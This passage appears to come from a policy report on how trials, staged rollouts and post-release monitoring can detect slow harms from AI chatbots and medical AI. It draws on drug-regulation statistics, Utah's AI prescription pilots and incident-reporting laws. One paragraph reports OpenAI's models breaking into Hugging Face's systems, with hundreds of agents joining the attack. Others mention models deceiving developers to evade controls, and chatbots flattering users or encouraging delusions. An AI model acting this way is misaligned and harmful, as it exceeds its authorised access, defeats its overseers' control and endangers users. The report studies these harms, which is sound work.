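An international guideline, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), sets target numbers for medicines intended for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening. About 1,500 people should take the medicine in total, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year.

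These numbers are enough to find common side effects that begin early, as most do. But a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000 has an 86% chance of affecting none of 1,500 people. One that affects 1 in 200, but only after nine months, has a 61% chance of affecting none of the 100 people who take the drug for a year. A one-year trial can't reveal a harm that takes two years to appear. Under the guideline, trials aren't expected to measure side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

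*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* shows how long the remaining harms can take to emerge. Among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first report of an adverse reaction and 10 years to the first withdrawal. Less serious problems are common. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, about a third of new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 later required significant safety action, most often a prominent new warning.

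### Staged release and Utah's AI prescriptions

In a staged release, the company writes down the conditions for each expansion, opens the system to a small group, and compares the results with the conditions. It then expands, waits or returns to an earlier stage. This catches common harms that appear within a stage, but delays access for everyone outside the group. It fails if the harm takes longer to appear than the stage lasts, or if the company relaxes a condition after failing to meet it.

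Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026. An app from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and other topical treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, of up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a sample of cases, plus any that involve a side effect or that the app passes to a human. ABC News reports a monthly sample of 10% of prescriptions, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly sampling.

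The app can advance only if it reaches 95% agreement with physicians, has no serious adverse events, and gets written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the app could be working under sampled review after three months.

If no serious harm occurs in 100 cases, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious harm. With 500 such cases, the bound is 0.6%, which would be 6,000 people if a million later used the app.

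| True rate of serious harm | Chance that 100 patients include no case | Chance that 500 patients include no case | Expected cases among a million patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 100 |

Five hundred cases would therefore almost certainly reveal a harm that affects 1 patient in 100, but would probably miss one that affects 1 in 1,000. Even this is slightly optimistic, because in the first stage physicians can correct the app's mistakes before the patient gets the prescription. The 100 good outcomes from that stage would mostly show that the app is safe when two physicians check its work. If 500 is the running total, only 400 patients use prescriptions that nobody checked first, and 400 cases without harm give an upper bound of 0.75% on the rate of harm.

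The agreement target is also a rough test with only 100 cases. If physicians agreed with only 90% of the app's prescriptions in the long run, the app would still have a 6% chance of getting at least 95 out of 100. If they agreed with 96%, about the figure Nolla reports from earlier cases, the app would have a 21% chance of missing the target.

In an earlier Utah pilot, the agreement rate depended on how agreement was defined. The pilot used an AI system from another company, Doctronic, to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one physician accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Under Nolla's 95% rule, the system would fail on the first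 figure and pass on the second. The second figure is also biased upward, because second opinions on doubtful cases can only raise the total.

Sampling finds even less. If 1 prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong and the app issues 1,000 a month, a 10% sample has about a 10% chance of including one of these errors in any month. The review of reported side effects should catch harms that patients notice, but a patient whose skin disease the app misdiagnosed as acne may conclude that the cream doesn't work and not report a side effect.

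This may be a reasonable amount of checking for acne creams, since doctors have decades of experience with the treatments and the app can choose only from an approved list. But the pilot isn't designed to find slow harms. Suppose people who use the app stop seeing dermatologists, who would have spotted a few early skin cancers. To find that harm, researchers would have to follow the patients for years and compare them with similar people who never used the app. The pilot ends after one year, and its conditions for expansion are based on how the app compares with physicians' opinions.

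Staged release also needs outcome measures from the start, because measurement that begins after an expansion cannot inform the decision to expand. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures were scheduled for later phases.

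A successful pilot can create pressure to expand. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approval of one AI product can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), objects to designs in which human review becomes occasional after the first cases. But expansion isn't automatic. After seven months, the Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians checking every request. Nolla also has a financial reason to be careful, because its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

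### Holdback groups

A staged release needs a comparison group to show what would have happened anyway. A company can create one, called a holdback group, by choosing users at random before a launch and leaving them on the old version while everyone else gets the new one. It then measures the same outcomes in both groups for months, and counts people in their original group even if they stop using the product.

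Companies with many users can make these groups very large. If a company with 100 million users withholds a new version from 1% of them, it can compare those million people with a million who have it and reliably detect effects of about 0.004 standard deviations. That precision applies only to things the company records automatically, such as messages sent. To measure loneliness, the company has to ask people, and if 2% of them answer, the smallest effect it can reliably detect rises to about 0.03 standard deviations. The answers may also mislead if the new version affects who replies.

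At the end of the experiment, the company can give both groups the same version for a few weeks. Any difference that persists comes from how months of use changed the people, because both groups are now using the same version. Google used this design to study search advertising, and found that people who had seen many poor ads kept ignoring ads after both groups saw the same ones.

The company has to maintain an old version and withhold any benefits of the new one from the holdback group. The method also misses effects that spread between people. If a chatbot leads its users to call their friends less often, friends in the holdback group become lonelier too, and the measured difference shrinks.

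### Long trials with heavy or vulnerable users

Holdback groups mostly contain average users, whose exposure may be low. A person who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours a day accumulates 360 hours in six months, while participants in the month-long trials described earlier accumulated only a few hours. A trial of heavy users can test levels of exposure that ordinary trials don't reach.

Researchers who suspect that a product is harmful cannot ethically assign lonely people to use it for two hours a day. They can instead recruit people who already use it heavily, randomly assign some of them to get either help cutting down or a version without the suspect feature, and measure whether they improve more than the others. The trial will miss people who quit before it began because of bad experiences, and it may miss harm that doesn't reverse when use falls.

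Vulnerable users need separate analysis because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary wellbeing for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Researchers who measure each person every week can see whether someone's mood tends to worsen after heavier use than is normal for them, though a bad week can also cause both the heavier use and the worse mood.

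Long trials are expensive and many participants drop out, so a public body may have to run them. Weidinger and colleagues describe how the American food chemist Harvey Wiley led multi-year experiments on volunteers who consumed suspected poisons, and they credit a central government agency with making work on that scale possible. No ethics committee would approve those experiments now, but a public funder that can wait years for results is still useful when a company wants an answer before its next launch.

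### Natural experiments from uneven rollout

When a product reaches some places before others, researchers can compare how outcomes change in each, as they did with Facebook's arrival at American colleges. Suppose a chatbot reaches schools in one region a year before it reaches those in another. During that year, pupils' average loneliness score rises from 40 to 44 in the first region and from 41 to 43 in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, (44 − 40) − (43 − 41) = 2 points. This estimate is right only if loneliness would have changed equally in both regions without the chatbot. Researchers can check whether it changed by similar amounts in earlier years, though something else may still have affected loneliness in one region that year.

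Like the Facebook study, such a comparison includes effects that pass between friends. The cost in precision is high, because pupils at the same school resemble one another. With 100 pupils in each of 20 schools, and 5% of the variation in loneliness due to differences between schools, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 ≈ 6

The 2,000 pupils then provide about as much information as 340 unrelated ones. Adding schools helps far more than adding pupils to the same schools.

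Chances to compare places with and without a system rarely arise by accident, because software companies can launch in most countries on the same day. A company can create one by choosing at random which cities get a feature first, but the comparison also needs many users in each city. Utah's first 500 acne patients are far too few to affect any statistic for a state of about 3.5 million people. Worldwide, there are still people to compare users with. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI. But many of these people have no internet access, so they differ from users in ways that also affect loneliness, schooling and work.

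### Leading indicators, and how to test them

A leading indicator changes before the harm does, so it could shorten a study from years to weeks. For companion chatbots, possible indicators include users cancelling more plans, asking friends fewer questions, and wanting to use the chatbot more while enjoying it less.

An indicator can predict a harm in individuals but still be a poor guide to a product's effect on that harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

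A company therefore has to test an indicator in two ways. It first checks whether people with a high score after one month are worse off after a year, allowing for how they were at the start. It then compares several randomised trials of different features or versions, to see whether those that raised the indicator most after a month also caused the most harm after a year. The second check would have revealed the problem with the heart drugs, but it requires several long trials, so a company can rely on the indicator in short studies only after those trials are done.

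Even a good indicator produces many false alarms when the harm is uncommon. Suppose 2% of users become seriously dependent within a year, and an early warning score flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 980, so only 14% of the people it flags will become dependent. The score is useful for comparing two versions of a product, but too inaccurate to justify locking individuals out.

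Drug regulators accept some of this uncertainty for serious diseases. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a medicine can go on sale because it improves an indicator, such as the size of a tumour. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* found that the main trials behind such approvals had a median of 164 patients and lasted 10 months. Of the 52 cancer drugs in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 later needed a safety measure, the first a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these measures were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. Dying patients may reasonably accept less safety evidence in exchange for earlier access, but that is harder to justify for a companion app.

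Public discussion can also provide early signs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum in which talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press covered the subject. Forum posts can therefore reveal a harm before journalists report it, though people who write about their dependence are already dependent.

Indicators also become less useful when companies reward teams for improving them. If managers want fewer late-night messages, engineers can limit messages after midnight, and users may talk longer in the evening instead.

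### Simulated months of use

A company can compress months of conversation into a few hours by having one AI model play the user. Testers write a varied set of characters with problems, habits and changing circumstances. The model plays each character in, say, 100 sessions with the chatbot, with the chatbot's memory switched on. At fixed points, testers ask the same question in the used account and in a fresh one. If the chatbot endorses a user's plan to cut off their sister in 2% of fresh accounts and 9% of used ones, the accumulated history has changed its behaviour. About 170 accounts of each kind would usually be enough to detect that difference.

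Testing a system with simulated users costs little and exposes nobody to harm. It could find sycophancy that grows as the system remembers more about a user. It could also find a false assumption that the system stores once and repeats for months, a danger that Li and colleagues raise. It cannot show how the system affects people, because a simulated user doesn't become lonelier or lose touch with a sister. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, results with simulated patients were a poor predictor of results with real people. A problem found in simulation is a good reason to fix the product before a trial, but the effect on users is still unknown if the simulation finds no problems.

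### Scenarios and expert forecasts

All these methods require someone to think of the harm first. In scenario analysis, a team starts with a bad outcome, such as a town in 2032 where few teenagers can settle an argument without a chatbot, and works backwards. At each step, the team asks what would have to happen, who would notice, and what someone could measure now. The most useful result is a list of early signs to look for in a trial. Teachers, social workers and former users should take part, because engineers tend to imagine technical failures.

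Experts can forecast how likely each possible harm is. They first give probabilities separately, then read one another's reasons, revise their estimates and combine them. Each question must be checkable, such as whether a one-year trial will find an increase in loneliness of at least 0.10 standard deviations. Organisers can later score each forecast by squaring its error, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A company with money for only two trials can use the forecasts to choose which harms to study.

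Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that nuclear and aviation safety rely on structured methods like these, and that AI developers don't yet use them widely. The methods cost little, but experts can all miss the same thing, as most participants did in the biological weapons survey described earlier, so a low forecast is a poor reason to cancel a study of a severe harm.

### A study of a companion chatbot with memory

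Suppose a company wants to add long-term memory to a companion chatbot with several million adult users. The following trial would test whether the feature makes users lonelier.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Loneliness on a standard questionnaire after 12 months, with time spent with other people as a second measure |
| Comparison group | People using the same chatbot without memory, assigned at random |
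| Size | 9,000 adults, so that about 3,000 in each group finish if a third drop out |
| Subgroup | People in the loneliest quarter of applicants, who make up a third of each group |
| Stopping rule | An independent committee checks loneliness every three months and can stop the trial for clear harm or a cluster of crises |
| Result that blocks wider release | The data cannot exclude an increase in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations overall, or 0.20 in the subgroup |

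The last rule puts the burden of proof on the company. With 3,000 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.05 standard deviations. If memory users end the year 0.03 standard deviations lonelier, the plausible range is −0.02 to 0.08 and the feature meets the overall limit. If they end it 0.06 lonelier, the range is 0.01 to 0.11 and the company must hold the feature back. A harmless feature has about a 97% chance of meeting the overall limit. With 500 people per group, that chance would fall to about 35%, so running a study too small to detect harm wouldn't help the company pass.

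The limit of 0.10 is a judgement about acceptable harm. It matches the difference in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found after people gave up AI for two weeks. A regulator might choose a stricter limit, but someone has to set it before the data arrive.

The interim checks need a stricter test than the usual 5% one, because using that test four times would raise the chance of at least one false finding to about 13%. The committee should stop the trial early for loneliness only if the difference is at least three times its standard error, or about 0.08 standard deviations. Suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies need immediate review, whatever the average results. Even if none occurred among the 4,500 people given memory, the trial could rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,500 a year.

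Outside researchers should collect the answers and publish the plan in advance. Participants should keep their version after the final survey, so that sadness about losing the chatbot doesn't distort their answers. They will notice whether the chatbot remembers them, which could also influence their answers, so the researchers need records of actual meetings with other people too. Paying each participant $100 would cost $900,000 in total. A pass would support release to adults only, and teenagers would need a separate trial.

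This comparison isolates memory. It cannot show whether companion chatbots in general make people lonelier, because both groups use one.

### Fast updates, rival products and unusual early users

If a company updates its chatbot as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a one-year trial will outlast five versions, and its result may describe a product that no longer exists. The company can avoid much of this problem by studying a feature that persists, such as memory, a warm manner or unprompted messages. Both groups in the trial get every new model at the same time, and only the feature differs. The trial measures the feature's average effect across that year's models.

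The effect of memory may still change with the model, since it could do more damage in a sycophantic one. Researchers can compare the effect before and after each update and run a new test if it jumps. The European Medicines Agency also uses evidence from related products, and its guideline recommends larger or longer studies if similar drugs have caused late harm. Evidence about an AI feature should likewise apply to its next version, unless that version works substantially differently.

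Rival products can make a harmful feature more likely to pass. Suppose 10% of the memory group turn memory off, while 40% of the comparison group use memory in another company's chatbot. The difference in exposure between the groups is then 50 percentage points instead of 100, so the measured effect is about half the real one. An observed increase of 0.04, with a range from −0.01 to 0.09, would meet the overall limit of 0.10. Dividing by 0.5 to correct for the smaller difference in exposure gives an estimated increase of 0.08, with a range from −0.02 to 0.18, which fails because the top of the range is above the limit.

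The company should therefore ask both groups about rival products and apply the limit to the corrected figure. Making that figure as precise as the original would take four times as many participants. The correction also assumes that the rival's memory feature has the same effect as the company's own. A regulator could reduce contamination by asking several companies to delay the same feature for the same randomly chosen people, but matching users across companies would raise privacy problems.

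Early users also differ from later ones. Suppose memory raises loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations in people with many friends, who make up 80% of the trial, and by 0.12 in people with few friends, who make up the other 20%. The trial's average is 0.04. If people with few friends later make up 70% of users, the average becomes 0.09. Researchers who know the mix of future users can calculate the new average in advance by weighting each group's result by its future share, but only for groups the trial included and traits it measured.

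Companies should therefore recruit people who would not normally volunteer, and repeat a smaller version of the trial each time the product reaches a new country or age group. Weidinger and colleagues describe a precedent in medicine, where reports of devices failing for patients of particular races led to new US guidelines on whom manufacturers should include in trials before release.

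## What can monitoring after release catch, and who acts on it?

A trial measures the harms its designers thought of, in the people they recruited. Monitoring after release can cover everyone who uses a system, for as long as they use it, and can reveal problems nobody predicted. But the harm has to leave evidence that somebody collects, and finding it does little good unless somebody has the power and a reason to respond.

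### What monitoring covers

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants. Their report, published in March, sorts monitoring into six categories, illustrated here with a health chatbot:

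| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of dosage answers that pharmacists grade as correct |
| Operational | Does it provide a consistent service? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and useful to people? | Whether users understand when to see a doctor |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Attempts to get instructions for poisoning someone |
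| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Whether it stores medical details lawfully |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether users put off seeing a doctor |

Most slow harms fall under human factors or large-scale impacts, where monitoring is weak. Companies often don't know whether a user is a child, a patient or a doctor. They also lack agreed measures of wellbeing and have no good way to record in their incident logs a harm that slightly affects thousands of people.

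The NIST report covers AI systems and the parts that interact with them directly, but not societal indicators or broader economic trends. A company could therefore monitor its own system in all six categories without learning whether young people in general had become lonelier or were struggling to find work.

Workshop participants also described more basic gaps. There are few trusted standards for what to measure, and some participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Others said it was unclear what a company should do after its monitoring detects something unusual.

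### Conversations, complaints and incident databases

The richest evidence is users' conversations, which AI companies hold. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study these conversations without having staff read them. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and the tool then groups similar summaries and labels the groups. Analysts see a group only if it includes enough different users.

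That protection hides small patterns. If the minimum were 1,000 users, analysts would never see a dangerous error that affected 300 speakers of one language. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers also acknowledge that it cannot determine what users intend or directly observe AI's full effects on society.

Usage analysis can still reveal problems on a scale that no other source could. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The quality of the chatbot's replies could matter greatly to people in that group, but the estimate doesn't show how many it helped or harmed, because most of what they went through next was outside the conversation.

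User complaints work best for catching sudden, irritating faults, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update within days. They are a poor guide to slow harms, because someone who enjoys flattery, or who is gradually forgetting how to write without help, is unlikely to complain. Asking users directly is also difficult. Workshop participants told NIST that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

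Public incident databases collect cases from many companies. The best known include the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Each uses its own criteria, and what they record depends heavily on news coverage. A rise in entries could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that more journalists are writing about it.

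These databases are most useful for harms that are strange enough to stand out, as the rare cancers caused by DES did. If a few people developed the same unusual delusion after long conversations with one chatbot, their cases would attract attention, but a few thousand extra cases of ordinary depression probably would not.

### How drug regulators look for signals

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and analysts search the reports for harms that appear unusually often with one product. A common measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), is the share of a product's reports that name a particular harm, divided by the same share for all other products.

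Suppose a regulator collected such reports about chatbots:

| | Reports naming the harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 60 | 2,000 | 3% |
| All other chatbots | 200 | 20,000 | 1% |

PRR = (60 ÷ 2,000) / (200 ÷ 20,000) = 3

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 4.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The example easily meets a common rule of thumb for when analysts should take a closer look, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports that name the harm, and a statistical test that makes chance unlikely.

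But the ratio doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Suppose 20 of 1,960 reports, about 1%, named the harm at first, and a news story then prompted 40 more users to report it. The harm would now appear in 60 of 2,000 reports, and the ratio would rise from 1 to 3 although the product hadn't changed. The chatbot may also attract people who were already at risk, as a companion app for lonely people would. Investigators therefore have to read the cases, check whether the problem began before the person used the product, and look for other evidence.

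Missing usage figures can make the ratio even more misleading. If this chatbot has 10 million users and the others have 20 million between them, the harm appears in 6 reports per million users of this chatbot and 10 per million users of the others. This chatbot then has the lower reported rate, and its ratio is high only because its users report so few other problems. A regulator could discover this only if the companies disclosed how many people used each product.

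Most harms also go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects were never reported. At that rate, 60 reports would represent 1,000 cases. If people reported only one harm in a thousand, the same 60 reports would represent 60,000 cases.

Under-reporting doesn't distort the ratio if every kind of harm goes unreported equally often. That is unlikely for AI, because users can more easily trace one shocking answer to a chatbot than two years of growing isolation. Many unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If 2,000 users of the first chatbot complained about a price rise, the harm's share of that chatbot's reports would fall to 1.5% and the ratio to 1.5, below the usual cut-off.

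### Health records and national statistics

Investigators can search records that hospitals and insurers already keep, instead of waiting for reports. The FDA, the US drug regulator, does this through a system called Sentinel. The organisations that hold the records run the same analysis on their own computers and send back totals, so the FDA doesn't need a central database of patients. The records show who took a drug as well as who became ill, so investigators can calculate the rate of illness among people who took it.

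This kind of active surveillance can find an increase in a common illness, as researchers did when they studied Vioxx using a health-care provider's records. Suppose 2 people in 1,000 go to hospital each year after harming themselves, and a chatbot raises that rate by a fifth among its users. There would be about 1,200 cases a year among 500,000 users, compared with 1,000 among 500,000 similar people who didn't use it. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large. With 50,000 people in each group, the figures would be 120 and 100, a difference that could easily be chance. Voluntary reports would probably miss the increase.

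Medical records don't normally show who uses a chatbot, so researchers would have to link them with the company's usage data. That would require consent or very strong privacy protections. Researchers would also have to account for other differences between heavy users and everyone else.

National statistics on health, education and work need no cooperation from AI companies, and they include people who never use AI. But they dilute any effect and rarely identify its cause. Suppose a chatbot makes its users lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations and 30% of the population uses it. The national average would rise by only 0.03. Comparing two yearly surveys of 5,000 people each has a margin of error of about 0.04, so it would probably miss the change. Even if it detected one, housing costs or a new social media app might explain it equally well.

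Linking statistics to individual use makes them more informative. The Danish researchers looked for effects on pay by matching workers' answers about chatbots to official records.

### What outsiders can see

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that no single group has a complete view of a deployed system. A company's staff can examine its models and training data. Regulators and contracted auditors may get part of that access, but independent researchers usually have to send the system questions and study the answers. These researchers can show that a chatbot gives bad advice about a drug, but not how many people received the advice or whether anyone followed it.

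Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, attribute the shortage of information to a lack of standard procedures, companies' unwillingness to share, and real concerns about privacy and trade secrets. They cite a precedent in Britain, where credit card companies continuously send anonymised payment data to the Office for National Statistics. AI companies could similarly report hours of use by age group, country and purpose. Those figures would provide the missing usage totals needed to calculate rates of harm, without giving a government anyone's conversations. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of private chats would threaten political freedom.

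The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The AI Act gives outside researchers no equivalent right. Researchers can ask people to donate their chat histories, but the volunteers may not resemble other users, and the histories don't show what happened after the conversations.

### What companies have to report

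California, New York and the EU now require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents.

| Law | Harm or event that counts | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A catastrophe as the law defines it; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
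| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious harm to property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Duty in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

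*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. Illinois has a similar law. The EU's AI Act also requires incident reports and monitoring for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

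The public will learn little from the American reports. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with anonymised, combined figures. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also keeps reports confidential, with the first summary due in 2028. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it prevents outside researchers from comparing products.

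California's law did not cover a prominent case in its first year. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on 10 August, an Office of Emergency Services official said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. LawAI, a research group, says it is "far from clear" whether state incident laws would require a report.

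The difficulty is that nobody died or was physically injured. A company also has to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers can argue about each of these conditions. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company later asked for a stronger law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

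Slow harms fall even further outside the American definitions. A developer would not have to report growing emotional dependence, lost skills, a gradual shift in political opinions or a decline in entry-level jobs. It also would not have to report thousands of separate injuries from bad medical advice, because they are not a "single incident".

The EU's definition is wider. A single death or serious harm to one person's mental health can count, and the AI system's contribution may be indirect. But someone still has to identify an incident or malfunction and connect it to the harm. If ten million people become slightly lonelier while a chatbot works as its developer intended, there may be no incident to report. The definition's list of harms also doesn't include lost jobs or skills.

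Regulators could fill part of this gap by requiring reports on a fixed schedule. Drug makers already submit periodic reviews that combine sales figures, new studies and suspected side effects. An AI company could do the same for users' emotional reliance or unaided skills, even if it thought nothing had gone wrong. California already requires large AI developers to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, by default every three months.

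### Deciding in advance what to do

One NIST workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A company can answer by deciding, before it has results, which findings will require action and who must take it. For example, it might track the share of teenagers who tell its chatbot they have nobody else to talk to. If that share stayed 20% above its January level for four weeks, the head of safety would have seven days to switch off the newest features for teenagers or explain in writing to an outside board why not.

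Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, describe a related practice for medical devices that use AI. Under FDA guidance, a plan sets out how the device may change after release and how the company will test each change. A chatbot developer's plan could also state which results would make it reverse an update. OpenAI paused work on Astra after a broadly similar trigger, but that trigger concerned what the model could do, not what had happened to its users.

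A company that tracks many measures will see frequent false alarms unless it designs its triggers carefully. Suppose it checks 20 measures every week and responds to any result so bad that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. It will get about one false alarm a week. If it waits for a result three standard errors worse than normal, it will get between one and two false alarms a year, but it will take longer to notice a real problem. A sensible plan might use the lower threshold to start an investigation and the higher one to restrict the product.

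Measures can become unreliable over time. Gasser and colleagues warn that people and AI systems adapt to whatever an overseer measures, both in tests before release and in monitoring afterwards. Ordinary changes in language can also make a measure less accurate. Suppose 1% of users are emotionally dependent all year, and an automatic detector finds 80% of them in January but only 40% in December, because people have started to describe their feelings differently. The company's figures will fall from 0.8% to 0.4%, and managers may wrongly conclude that they have halved the problem. Human reviewers can catch this by regularly checking a random sample of conversations, including ones the detector did not flag. Gasser and colleagues also want independent reviews and expiry dates for measures, so that nobody keeps using one out of habit.

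### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

When a company runs an AI system on its own computers, it can respond quickly by changing the system's instructions, disabling a feature, blocking a group of users or rolling back to an earlier version. Vadlamani and colleagues note that there is rarely time to retrain the whole model. Regulators can also act quickly if the law gives them the power.

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that the DMV called Waymo's freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Another car had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026).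 Within a week Waymo had stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, although the order applied only in California. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept running on city streets.

Waymo says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the DMV acted on near misses. It could do so because other drivers could see the cars drive badly, Waymo needed a state permit, one company controlled the whole fleet, and passengers had other ways to travel. Few of these conditions hold for a chatbot that slowly makes some of its users more isolated.

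A quick response does not always solve the problem for good. Potter reports that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway trips in California. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Recalling a driverless car usually means fixing its software, and the company can keep the cars away from the dangerous situation until the fix is ready.

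How much the pause improved safety is also uncertain, because some passengers presumably switched to cars with human drivers. Waymo's favourable comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so we can't tell from it which was more dangerous there. The DMV had to decide without that evidence, but the decision was less risky because a ban is easy to reverse.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts usually act much later. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, almost four years after ChatGPT's release. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI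 says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. The company also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

These are allegations, and the cases may take years to resolve. In a private lawsuit, the injured person or their family generally has to show that the product helped cause a particular injury. Chat logs can make this easier than it is for many products, because they preserve exactly what the system wrote. But a court can't tell from the logs what would have happened without the system, and someone who became slightly lonelier over three years would have little chance of winning damages. State officials can often sue over misleading safety claims without proving the cause of every injury, which makes their cases better suited to widespread harm.

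Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that companies keep private when monitoring is voluntary, because courts can order them to hand over internal documents. A company may change its product long before a verdict. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company announced parental controls the following week. The timing suggests that legal pressure played a part, though OpenAI may already have been planning the controls.

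Even so, liability corrects a problem only after somebody has suffered enough harm to sue. If a harm takes five years to appear and a case takes another three, a child who starts using a product at 10 will be 18 when the court decides.

### When withdrawal is difficult

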